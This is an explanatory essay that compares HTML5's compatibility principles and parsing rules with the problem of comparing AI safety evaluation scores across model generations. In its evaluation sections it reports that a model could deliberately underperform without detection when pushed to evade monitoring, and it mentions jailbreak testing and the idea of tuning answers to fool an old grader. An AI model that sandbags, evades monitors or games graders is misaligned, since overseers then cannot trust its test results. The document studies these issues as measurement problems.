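# HTML5's backward compatibility and the comparability of AI safety evaluations across model generations

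## What do backward compatibility and comparable safety scores mean?

HTML5 is the fifth major version of HTML, the language for writing web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published it as a finished recommendation in October 2014. Its designers had to ensure that new browsers could still display existing pages and that pages using new features remained usable in older browsers. Software engineers call the first property backward compatibility and the second forward compatibility.

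AI developers face a related problem when they measure safety. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test each new model before release and publish the scores, which readers compare with the previous model's. That comparison is sound only if a score means the same thing for both models. The link between the two problems is an analogy, and neither field has an established theory that connects them.

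### Pages, browsers and trees

A markup language adds labels to ordinary text. In HTML, these labels are called tags. The tag `<p>` marks the start of a paragraph, and `</p>` marks its end. An element consists of the two tags and everything between them. Elements can contain other elements, as when a paragraph contains a link, and they can have attributes, such as the address a link leads to.

A browser, such as Chrome, Safari or Firefox, fetches this text and displays the page. Its parser first turns the text into a tree of elements. In a small example from WHATWG's *Introduction* to the current HTML standard, the root html element has two branches, a head that holds the page's title and a body that holds a heading and a paragraph. The tree is called the Document Object Model, or DOM. The browser keeps it in memory, where scripts, which are small programs in the page, can change it, for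 instance by giving a link a new address.

The tree differs from the text in some places. For historical reasons, browsers drop any blank space before the head and move blank space after the body to the body's end. Two browsers with different parsing rules can build different trees from the same file, so a script on an old page may work in one and fail in the other.

### Compatibility in two directions

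A DVD player that plays audio CDs is backward compatible, because the newer machine handles the older disc. Black-and-white television sets were forward compatible with colour broadcasts, because sets built before the colour signal existed still showed the programme in shades of grey. This is also an example of graceful degradation, in which new content gives a usable but poorer result on equipment that does not support it.

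Orchard (2008), in *Extending and Versioning Languages*, a draft for the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, gave both ideas an exact form. Write D(L) for the texts that a language L defines and A(L) for the texts that its rules allow. A(L) is typically the larger set, because a language can tolerate things it does not define. A new language L2 is then backward compatible with an old language L1 if

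- A(L2) contains all of D(L1), and
- every text in D(L1) is compatible with L2.

For forward compatibility the roles are reversed: A(L1) must contain all of D(L2), and every text in D(L2) must be compatible with L1.

The second condition matters because Orchard defines a language as a set of texts together with a mapping from texts to information, so a text has a meaning as well as a form. A new browser that accepted every old page but displayed the headings as footnotes would satisfy the first condition and fail the second.

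### From HTML 4 to the Living Standard

The W3C completed HTML 4 in 1997. A year later, its members decided to stop developing HTML and rebuild it on XML, a stricter general-purpose markup language. The first result, XHTML 1.0, appeared in 2000 and restated HTML 4 in XML syntax without adding features. Even a minor syntax error prevents a browser from fully displaying an XML page, while the same browser ignores the error in ordinary HTML. The W3C also began work on XHTML2, which was incompatible with both HTML and the earlier XHTML.

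At a W3C workshop in 2004, two browser makers, Mozilla and Opera, proposed extending HTML instead. They lost the vote, 14 to 8. Apple, Mozilla and Opera then announced that they would continue the work in their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Backward compatibility was one of its founding principles. The W3C later decided to support the project, and in 2007 it formed a working group to develop HTML5 with WHATWG. In 2009 it decided to let the XHTML2 group's charter expire.

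By 2011 the W3C wanted to publish a finished HTML5, while its partner WHATWG wanted to keep correcting and extending a single document. WHATWG announced that it would drop the version number, call its specification "HTML" and treat it as a "living standard". The W3C published HTML5 in 2014, HTML 5.1 in 2016 and HTML 5.2 in 2017. In 2019 the two bodies agreed to collaborate on one version, WHATWG's continuously updated HTML Living Standard.

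W3C's *HTML5 Differences from HTML4* (2014) explains that HTML5 replaced HTML 4, XHTML 1 and DOM Level 2 HTML, the specification that defined how scripts work with the document tree. HTML 4 had not given browser makers enough information to build browsers that behaved consistently with one another or could handle the pages actually on the web. HTML5 was also meant to stay compatible with the way existing browsers handled content, and this aim shaped its design principles and parsing rules.

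### The parts of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or has abilities that could cause serious harm. A benchmark is a named, reusable test with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers published in January 2026, breaks an evaluation into parts.

The task comes first: a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A safety task might be a request for help with a fraud, with the criterion that the answer must give no usable help. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies from one run to the next. The harness is the software that gives tasks to the model, supplies its tools and limits, and collects its answers. (Anthropic separates the software that runs the test from the software that lets the model act as an agent; "harness"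 here covers both.)

A grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, then decides whether each answer passes. Programs are fast and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that has an unexpected form. AI models can grade open-ended answers, but they may not give the same verdict twice, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human judgment. Human experts are the most trusted graders, but also the slowest and most expensive. With any grader, the verdict depends on how the criteria are written. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though this gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

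The score combines all these verdicts into one number, and the rule for combining them can change that number a good deal. If an agent passes each trial of a task with probability 0.75, the chance that it passes all of three independent trials is 0.75³, or about 0.42, and the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. A tester could correctly report 0.75, 0.42 or 0.98 for the same agent on the same task, depending on the rule.

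Safety testers have reason to use the strict rule when a single failure is enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A score from this test means little without the value of n.

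### System cards and model names

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, and it includes the model's safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released together. It places all three at the company's "High" capability level for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and describes the resulting safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also condenses its reports into summaries of each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards.

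Some statements in these reports compare model generations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions), but more than earlier Sonnet models did. Readers can assess such a claim only if they know how the earlier models were measured.

The figures in a card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Anyone who copied the first figures into a comparison needs to know which edition of the card those figures came from.

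Model names cause a similar problem. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while a product name may refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's reference for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, lists both the plain name "gpt-4o" and dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The name "chat-latest" shows the problem more clearly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company updated the model behind it in June, August, October and November 2026, so a researcher who tested "chat-latest" in July and again in December would have tested two different models under one name.

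Even an unchanged model can perform differently if the software around it changes. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in how images were encoded for them, without changing the models' names. The fault had degraded their understanding of images, and OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

### What a model tends to do and what it is able to do

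Safety evaluations test either behaviour or capability, and the two kinds of results need to be interpreted differently. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, for example whether it refuses a dangerous request or stays within the permissions a user has given it. Capability tests measure what it can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended computer system.

The GPT-6 Astra card covers both behaviour and capability tests. One behaviour test uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. Its score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions do not break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In the capability tests, OpenAI found that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical"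 level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A higher safe completion rate is an improvement, but a higher score on a test of hacking ability means that the model could do more damage if it misbehaved or someone misused it, so the developer needs stronger safeguards. A four-point drop would therefore be worrying on the first test and, taken at face value, reassuring on the second.

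Capability tests and behaviour tests also go wrong in different ways. A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do, so a low score misleads if the model did not try or the harness held it back. OpenAI found that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without being detected. A behaviour test can accidentally measure ability. OpenAI's graders for the repeated jailbreak attacks judge whether an answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. A weak model may pass because its help is useless, and a more capable successor that complies just as readily would then score worse.

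### From 0.97 to 0.93

Suppose a model had a safe completion rate of 0.97 in last year's system card, and its successor has a rate of 0.93 in this year's card on a test with the same name. The reported failure rate has more than doubled, from 3% to 7%. If the figures are comparable, a customer might reasonably delay an upgrade, and a regulator might ask the developer what went wrong.

The same two figures could have resulted without any decline in safety if the developer had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, tightened its policy on what counts as a safe answer, or changed the grader. OpenAI says in the Astra card that because policies, graders and datasets change over time, readers should generally not directly compare scores from earlier cards with the new ones unless the new card's own table includes the earlier scores.

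The first of Orchard's two conditions is usually easy to meet, since a new model can take most old tests. The second, that the result still carries the same information, is much harder to establish. Whether a drop from 0.97 to 0.93 shows that safety fell depends on the tasks, the harness, the grader and the two models.

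## How did HTML5 keep old pages and old browsers working?

*HTML Design Principles* (van Kesteren and Stachowiak, 2007) sets out the W3C working group's aims for the design of HTML5. Its editors worked for two browser makers, Opera and Apple, and the group voted 51 to 2, with one formal objection, to publish the draft.

Two of the principles deal with compatibility over time. "Support Existing Content" means that a browser that follows HTML5 should handle most existing pages as their authors and readers expect. "Degrade Gracefully" means that a page that uses new features should still be usable in older browsers that lack them.

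People in the group sometimes confused Degrade Gracefully with Support Existing Content. In September 2007 a contributor to its mailing list suggested that browsers' tolerance of badly written pages was an example of Degrade Gracefully. Stachowiak (2007) replied that it belonged under Support Existing Content, and that the two principles were "mirror images of each other". He added that Support Existing Content protected pages, not specifications. HTML5 could drop an HTML 4 feature that nobody used, but browsers had to keep handling anything that real pages relied on, even if no specification had mentioned it.

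### What authors may write and what browsers must accept

HTML5 has one set of rules for people who write pages and a much more tolerant set for browsers. Van Kesteren and Stachowiak call what authors may write the "conforming language" and what browsers must handle the "supported language". The supported language includes all of the conforming language and much more. Degrade Gracefully mainly governs the conforming language, because it restricts the design of new features, while Support Existing Content mainly governs the supported language.

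This split let the group tidy up HTML for authors without breaking old pages. W3C's *Tree construction* (2012), part of a draft of the HTML5 specification, includes parsing rules for many tag names that authors may no longer use, and browsers must still implement those rules. Stachowiak made the same point about `vspace`, an old attribute that adds blank space above and below an image. Dropping it from the conforming language would make no difference to browsers, while dropping it from the supported language would be worse than useless, since browsers would still have to implement it, "but without a spec to go on".

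Orchard's definition of backward compatibility covers only the texts that the old language defined, but HTML5's designers had a harder job. Much of the web had never been valid HTML of any version, and some pages worked only because browsers had implemented an old specification incorrectly. The new parsing rules had to produce acceptable results for those pages too.

### A bold tag that closes too early

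Overlapping tags are the best-known error in old pages. The *HTML Design Principles* gives the example `<b>a<i>b</b>c</i>`, where `<b>` starts bold text and `<i>` starts italic text. The `</b>` tag closes the bold before the italic that began inside it has ended. Elements in a tree cannot overlap, so the browser has to repair the error, and the page's styles and scripts may depend on how it does so.

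HTML5 specifies the repair. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, a chapter of the current standard, has a slightly longer example with the same error:

`<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>`

The parser first divides the text into tokens (start tags, end tags and characters). It then builds the tree one token at a time, keeping two records. The stack of open elements holds the elements the parser is currently inside. The list of active formatting elements holds styling elements, such as bold and italic, that the author has opened and not yet closed.

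1. When the parser has read the "3", the stack contains html, body, p, b and i, and the list contains b and i.
2. The end tag `</b>` arrives. The parser takes b off both records. Because i sits inside b, it also comes off the stack, but it stays on the list, since the author has not closed it.
3. The "4" arrives. The parser finds i on the list but not on the stack, so it creates a second i element and puts the "4" inside.
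4. The end tag `</i>` closes the second i element, and the "5" goes directly into the paragraph.

The resulting tree is:

```
p
├─ "1"
├─ b
│  ├─ "2"
│  └─ i
│     └─ "3"
├─ i
│  └─ "4"
└─ "5"
```

The reader sees a bold 2, a bold italic 3 and an italic 4, which is almost certainly what the author wanted. In every browser that follows the rules, a script that counts italic elements will find two, although the author typed only one `<i>` tag.

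Other repairs move parts of the page. In `<b>1<p>2</b>3</p>`, a paragraph begins inside bold text and ends outside it. The parser moves the paragraph out of the bold element and creates a new bold element inside the paragraph, around only the "2". A bold tag is not allowed directly inside a table, so if one appears there, the parser places the bold element before the table. WHATWG calls the handling of errors in tables "especially strange" and attributes this to historical reasons.

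These repairs do not make the markup correct, so a conformance checker, which authors use to test their pages, must still report an error. A browser may stop at an error instead of repairing it, but if it continues, it must make the specified repair.

From HTML 2 to HTML 4, the language officially followed the parsing rules of SGML, an older markup standard, but few browsers, if any, ever parsed web pages that way. The tools that authors used to check their pages did follow SGML, so a checker and a browser could read the same page differently. WHATWG says this mismatch "wasted decades of productivity". For HTML5, the working group started from what browsers did.

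That worked well where browsers behaved the same way. W3C's *DefinitionCompatibility*, a page from the working group's 2007 wiki, explains that where they differed, standardising one browser's behaviour could break pages written for another. No set of rules could have preserved every old page exactly, because the old browsers had always handled some of those pages differently.

### Text for a browser that cannot play the video

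The designers could not change browsers that people had already installed, so they had to design new features around how those browsers would handle them. Browsers generally ignore tags they do not recognize and display the text inside, which was especially useful.

Suppose a page contains this:

`<video src="talk.mp4">Read the <a href="talk.html">transcript</a>.</video>`

A page can include a sentence with a link to a transcript between its video tags. A browser that supports video displays a player and hides the sentence. An older browser ignores the unfamiliar tags but displays the link, so the reader can still get the transcript. The text between the tags is called fallback content. The `<canvas>` element, an area on which scripts can draw, works the same way.

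Fallback was one of several techniques. The mailing-list message *HDP: Revised "Degrade Gracefully" Principle* (2007) contrasts fallback with the treatment of `<section>` and `<aside>`, two new elements for organising a page. Every browser should display their content, so they need no substitute text. Page authors can use a simple style rule to imitate the elements' intended appearance in older browsers. For new scripting functions, van Kesteren and Stachowiak suggest that page authors supply their own slower script when a browser lacks the built-in version.

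The style-rule technique failed in Internet Explorer, the most widely used browser of the time. According to the W3C wiki page, the browser treated every unknown element as empty. Given `<section>Some news</section>`, it created an empty section element, placed the words after it, and treated the closing tag as another stray element. Readers could still see the words, but a style rule meant to put a border around each section would not enclose them.

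Other browsers had milder problems. Some could not determine whether an unknown element belonged inside a paragraph or should end it. In Firefox, a new element meant to enclose several paragraphs did not always do so. Old browsers accepted new tags but built different document trees from them, so a technique that relied on the tree could fail even when the text still appeared.

### One parser for every version

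The HTML5 draft ruled out keeping an old parser for old pages and writing a new one for HTML5, which might have spared browser makers much of this work. In May 2007, 456 Berea Street's *Browsers will treat all versions of HTML as HTML 5* quoted the draft's requirement that browsers process everything labelled `text/html`, the usual label for web pages, according to the new specification. A page written for HTML 3.2 in 1997 would go through the same parser as a page written for HTML5.

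The blogger had been puzzled by the principle Support Existing Content, then recently renamed from "Don't Break The Web", and didn't see how publishing a new version of HTML could break an old page. A new version could do so because browsers would use a single parser for every page, so any change to the rules would also change how they read existing pages.

The single set of rules has one important exception, "quirks mode", in which browsers imitate certain behaviours of browsers from the 1990s. Many pages begin with a doctype, a declaration that once stated the page's version of HTML. Browsers now use it mainly to decide whether to switch to quirks mode. WHATWG's rules still put a page into quirks mode if, for example, its doctype has no name. Van Kesteren and Stachowiak had wanted new browsers to be able to handle existing pages without switching modes, but they did not require it.

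The W3C has since made it a general principle that the web has no versions. *The web is unversioned* (Moon and Guy, 2025), written on behalf of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, argues that giving the web version numbers would conflict with the idea that there is one web.

### What the designers did not promise

Both principles are weaker than their names suggest. Van Kesteren and Stachowiak call them "pragmatic rules of thumb" that designers must balance against one another. Support Existing Content covers "most existing content", and designers are expected to weigh the benefit of a change against the harm of breaking existing pages. For Degrade Gracefully, the editors expected designers to give most weight to the software that web authors were likely to care about, rather than support every browser ever made. They also accepted that some features could not degrade at all. A new scripting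 function, for instance, is no use in a browser that does not run scripts.

HTML5's designers aimed for a result that people could use in old browsers. Nobody promised that an old browser would build the same tree as a new one or offer the same features. In the video example, the old browser shows a link to a transcript, which counts as success under the Degrade Gracefully principle. Calling HTML5 "parseable by old software" would therefore overstate what its designers undertook.

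A new version of HTML could change what an old page means without changing how it looks. The W3C wiki page gives the example of the `<s>` element, which draws a line through text. If a new version redefined it to mean "text proposed for deletion", most browsers would display old pages as before, but a struck-out price on an old shop page would officially become a proposal to delete the price. Such a change would fail Orchard's second condition.

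### A clean break or a version switch

One of the two serious alternatives open to HTML5's designers was XHTML 2, a clean break with the past that the W3C abandoned in 2009. A strict parser needs no rules for overlapping tags or misplaced table contents, so it is smaller and easier to get right. Page authors find their mistakes immediately, and the tree that a script works on matches what the author typed. Old pages could still have worked, because browsers could have kept their existing HTML parsers for them and used a new one for XHTML 2.

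The trouble was with new pages in old browsers. The W3C wiki page ranks changes by how much damage they do, and it ranks a new feature as much less damaging if the old way of doing the same job remains available, as it did with `<video>` and `<canvas>`. Some XHTML 2 proposals introduced a replacement while removing or discouraging the existing method. For example, XHTML 2 replaced the `<script>` element with a new `<handler>` element, which existing browsers could not run. An author who moved to XHTML 2 would therefore have lost readers at once and seen the benefits only when most people had changed browsers. Van Kesteren and Stachowiak noted that authors are often reluctant to use features that cause problems in older browsers. Under the heading "Evolution Not Revolution", they recommended keeping the classic HTML syntax, because a switch to XML would require authors to change whole pages.

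Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, corrected faults in how Internet Explorer 6 laid out pages, which broke sites designed around those faults. For Internet Explorer 8, Microsoft introduced an instruction called `X-UA-Compatible`, which let developers specify the browser version whose behaviour a page needed. In January 2008, the company announced that pages without the instruction would get version 7's behaviour. After web developers objected, it reversed the default in March 2008, so that such pages would get the newest behaviour.

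For an old page, version targeting offers a stronger guarantee than HTML5 does. If the browser contains the old software, it builds the same tree and layout that the page's author tested, including any faults. This guarantee mattered a great deal to companies that had built internal systems for one version of Internet Explorer and had no plans to rewrite them. Microsoft could also correct its newest version without worrying about old sites.

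The drawback is that old versions accumulate. The browser maker has to keep each one working and fix its security flaws, and a competitor that wants to display the same pages has to imitate Microsoft's old faults. Page authors are also constrained, because a page tied to version 7 cannot adopt one new feature without moving to a new version and accepting every other change. HTML5's editors preferred designs that let old pages adopt new features without unrelated changes, and let browser makers extend their existing code instead of building separate modes.

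### How browser makers decide what they may break

Because HTML has one parser and no versions, any correction to it may break somebody's page. In *Web Platform Design Principles*, the W3C's current guidance, Thomson and Yasskin (2026) advise designers to find out how websites use a feature before changing it. Designers can add a counter to a popular browser or search the HTTP Archive, a public collection of data on how millions of sites work. The benefit of the change must "significantly outweigh" the harm to users of the pages it breaks, including pages that rely on unofficial features or even browser bugs. But designers are also told not to assume that a change is impossible until they have checked.

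The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, consider how many page views and sites a change affects and how badly it breaks them. They usually regard a change as safe if it affects no more than about one in 100,000 page loads. The figure is a guide, and a small group of approvers makes the final judgment.

Nielsen's *Notes from the Chrome Team's "Blink principles of web compatibility"* points out that the counters also exclude many company computers, users in China, and other browsers built from Chromium's code. A feature that survives mainly on companies' internal sites could therefore look rarer than it is.

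A recent change to drop-down menus shows how developers use such figures. For years, the parser kept only the tags for options, groups of options and dividing lines inside `<select>`, the element that creates these menus. Chrome's developers wanted to let authors put richer content in menus, so they had to change the parsing rules. Some old pages would then produce a different tree.

The proposal, *HTML parser changes for stylable &lt;select&gt;* (2024), reported that the parser was discarding tags inside menus on about 0.3% of page loads, 300 times the usual safe level. Many of the discarded tags made no difference to the page, so that figure was an upper limit on the damage. Of 19 affected sites examined, 13 would still work as before. One of the others never closed its `<select>` tag, so the new parser put a large part of the page inside the menu. On another, a script copied the menu's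 contents into a menu of its own, which filled up with stray line breaks.

The nineteen sites were a small sample taken from the top of a longer list, not chosen at random. One participant in the discussion counted three of them as truly broken and applied that proportion to the HTTP Archive's data on 16 million mobile sites, which gave an estimate of about 4,300 broken sites.

In a safer design, the parser would have accepted the new content only inside a `<button>` or `<datalist>` tag within the menu. Existing pages had those tags there on only 0.001% and 0.0001% of page loads, respectively, and the proposer preferred this option. Others objected that it would make every future author write extra markup to protect a small number of old pages. They also thought the simpler rule would fix some pages that were already broken.

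The simpler rule was chosen, subject to a trial. *Intent to Ship* (Arhar, 2024) asked for approval to release it. One approver, Chris Harrelson, said Chrome would have to try the change on real users before it could know what the final rules should be. *Intent to Experiment* (Freed, 2025) announced the change for Chrome 134 and allowed sites that broke to restore the old behaviour up to version 140.

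The developers permanently kept part of the old behaviour. Under the old rules, an `<input>` tag, which creates a form field, closed any menu that the author had left open. Chrome preserved this rule for an `<input>` placed directly inside a menu, but Chromium's *Allow &lt;input&gt; in &lt;select&gt; with wrapper tags* relaxed it where another tag stands between the two. Cirkel (2026) later announced in *Intent to Ship* that Firefox 153 would turn on the new parsing by default, after a test in an earlier pre-release version, and that the team could reverse the change if sites broke.

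Chrome's proposal *Intent to Ship: Customizable select listbox* warns that an old browser's parser deletes the rich content in new menus, leaving plain menus. This deletion also makes the usual remedy, a script that imitates the new menu, awkward because the script will not find the deleted content in the document tree.

Browser makers sometimes remove a feature, which requires a stronger argument. XSLT is a language from 1999 for turning XML data into web pages. Freed (2025) reported in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that sites used XSLT's main scripting interface on about 0.05% of page loads, some 50 times the level usually considered safe for removal. Of roughly 220 sites the developers surveyed, about 72% still worked without XSLT. Freed argued that the removal was justified because the ageing code behind XSLT exposed all of Chrome's users to attack, including the great majority who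 never visited a page that needed it. Most web developers who commented publicly opposed the plan.

Chrome began warning developers in October 2025 and offered a replacement script that most broken sites could add with a single line. It ended support for XSLT with version 158, released on November 17, 2026, as the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 158」が公開* (2026). Six days later, Newswire's AI-written article *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) reported a check of 36 New Zealand sites' sitemaps, which are lists of a site's pages meant mainly for search engines. Nine now appeared in Chrome as raw code instead of a neat table, though search engines could still read them. Sites that still need XSLT can apply to keep it until August 17, 2027.

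## What would the same promise require of a safety evaluation?

HTML5's two compatibility principles are Support Existing Content, which covers old pages in new browsers, and Degrade Gracefully, which covers new pages in old browsers. If a safety test corresponds to a page and a model to a browser, the first principle becomes a promise that new models can take old tests, and the second becomes a promise that old models can take new tests.

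Evaluators already do both. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Its documentation includes *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, which offers two ways to compare an old model with a new one after a test is revised. Users can rerun the old model on the revised test, or they can install the earlier version of the test and run the new model on it. Either way, both models are scored on the same version.

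The analogy is imperfect because a web page should give readers much the same result in every browser, while a test should give different results for models that behave differently. For a test, the relation between behaviour and score has to stay constant, so a model that behaves just as its predecessor did should get the same score, and one that behaves worse should get a lower score.

### The test as the old browser

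In a competing version of the analogy, the test is the old software and the new model's answers are the new page. Engineers built the harness and the grader for the answers models gave at the time. Both must now handle a newer model, which may give longer answers, use a tool where its predecessor wrote text, or refuse in unfamiliar words.

Suppose a grading program counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains the words "I can't help with that". A newer model might decline by explaining the danger and suggesting something safer, and the program would record a failure, much as Internet Explorer misread `<section>`. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) checked how much this kind of error could matter across six leading models. Using a keyword rule instead of an AI grader to spot refusals would have changed four of five findings and reversed some of them.

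Treating the test as the page helps with planning because it shows which model has to take which test. A comparison can still fail when both models take the same test if the grader misreads one model's answers, and treating the test as the browser explains that failure.

Incentives also differ under the rival mapping. Web authors add fallback content because they want old browsers to show something useful. If a developer shaped a model's answers to suit an old grader, the scores would rise, but they would be worse evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

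### Running the test, matching the scale, reaching the same conclusion

"Compatible" can mean three things when a new model takes an old test, each harder to establish than the one before:

- **The test still runs.** The model can attempt the tasks, and the grader returns a verdict.
- **The scores are on the same scale.** A score of 0.93 stands for the same level of performance in both models.
- **The scores support the same conclusion.** A score of 0.93 justifies the same judgment about how safe each model is.

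For old pages, van Kesteren and Stachowiak aimed mostly for the first of these and for what authors and readers expected to see. A safety comparison also needs a matching scale and a sound conclusion, because readers can often see that a page has broken but can't tell from a score alone that it has lost its meaning.

Some evaluation software already tracks changes that affect running a test separately from changes that affect its scores. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every test a label such as 3-A. The letter changes when old commands for running the test may fail, for instance because someone renamed a setting from `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. The number changes when scores from the two versions may no longer be comparable, for instance after a change to the tasks, the prompts or the scoring. The label doesn't track whether a score still supports the same conclusion about safety.

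An agent that cannot finish a task may do no harm only because it never got far enough. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, therefore compares two model generations only on combinations of task and harness where both models met its standards for completeness and capability. That left 812 combinations for two Qwen models and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. This restriction makes the comparison within each pair fairer, but it excludes tasks that only the newer model can complete, which may be the ones where it could do the most damage.

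Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose researchers compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the standard one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless because the figures estimate different quantities. They argue that the same mistake is common in AI safety testing, where two "attack success rates" may use different definitions of success.

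Scoring models on the same scale does not guarantee a sound conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could apply that rule identically to every model for years and learn nothing about safety.

Real tests can have a milder form of the same fault. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, fitted better with tests of reasoning than with tests of bias. A new model that scores higher may be better at reasoning without being less biased.

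### What goes into a score

A score depends on much more than the model:

score = f(model, tasks, prompts, harness, budget, grader, policy)

| Component | What it covers | A change that could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot, and anything the developer runs alongside it | A filter starts blocking requests before they reach the model |
| Tasks | The situations in the test | Harder cases replace easy ones |
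| Prompts | The exact wording and format | Multiple-choice questions become open questions |
| Harness | The software and tools around the model | The software splits each question into parts |
| Budget | Time, attempts and computation | The time limit doubles |
| Grader | Whoever or whatever gives the verdict | Someone rewords the grader's instructions |
| Policy | The definition of an unsafe answer | Some medical advice newly counts as unsafe |

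The policy and the grader are separate components because a grader can apply a good definition badly, and because a developer might keep the grader but change the definition it applies.

It is not always obvious what counts as the model. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Companies may also place filters in front of their models. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models requests for harmful help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores, but only because filters had blocked every request before it reached either model. Those scores are useful to a customer buying the same filtered service, but they can't be meaningfully compared with the scores of a successor tested without the filter.

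The budget is easy to overlook. In an example from Inspect Evals, GPT-4o takes version 3 of a machine-learning engineering test, and GPT-5 takes version 4, in which the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per task. If GPT-5 scores higher, the extra time could explain some or all of the gain.

Small changes to a grader's instructions can have large effects on safety results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one AI model grade them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers never changed. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the grades, so the experiment does not show which wording was most accurate.

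Question format matters too. Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open versions of the same questions and found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. An AI model graded the open answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

### Why fixed conditions may not be enough

A difference between two scores can be attributed to the model only if the other components stayed the same, or if the tester knows how much each change contributed. Even then, it can be attributed only to the model as a whole. *V³AST-Bench*, for example, cautions that its comparisons between generations do not isolate the effect of training.

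Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score on a task as a sum:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here φ is the observed score and θ is the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The next terms are systematic shifts caused by the phrasing of the task (x), settings such as how much randomness the model uses (h), and context such as background instructions (c). The dots stand for other influences, and ε is random error. The same equation can describe a behaviour test if θ is the model's tendency to behave safely.

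Now add up all the systematic shifts and call the total k. Leaving random error aside, the difference between model B's score and model A's is

φ<sub>B</sub> − φ<sub>A</sub> = (θ<sub>B</sub> − θ<sub>A</sub>) + (k<sub>B</sub> − k<sub>A</sub>)

If the test conditions affect both models equally, the last bracket is zero and the difference in scores equals the difference in safety, which is the argument for keeping conditions fixed.

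But the same conditions can affect two models differently. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the grader's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's result by up to 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by only 2.1. Gringras tried a harness that breaks a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them, and combines the results. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A tester who knows how changing the harness affected the old model therefore cannot simply apply the same correction to the new one.

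Keeping every condition fixed can also be the wrong choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always use the same grader and scoring criteria when they compare models. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Whether evaluators should also fix the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To learn the most a model can do, they have to find a prompt that suits it, and an old prompt may suit a new model badly. In that case it may make more sense to put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model.

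The guidance mostly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave. The case for fixed prompts seems stronger for behavioral tests, because customers will probably send a new model many of the same requests they sent the old one.

Either approach requires good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to log the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the scoring set-up and whether safeguards were on. The serving company matters because the same model can produce noticeably different results when different companies run it.

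### Measurement invariance

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests, a fair comparison between groups requires measurement invariance. This means that two test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test full of long English word problems would lack measurement invariance, because a pupil still learning English would tend to score lower than an equally good mathematician who is fluent.

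*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* gives a more exact definition, which comes from Mellenbergh. Let Y be the answers, Z the trait and X the group. The test is invariant if

f(Y | Z = z, X = x) = f(Y | Z = z)

for every value of Z and X, where f is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once you know the trait, learning the group tells you nothing more about the likely answers. X can be any variable, so it can be the generation a model belongs to. An invariant safety test would give equally safe models from 2025 and 2026 the same expected score.

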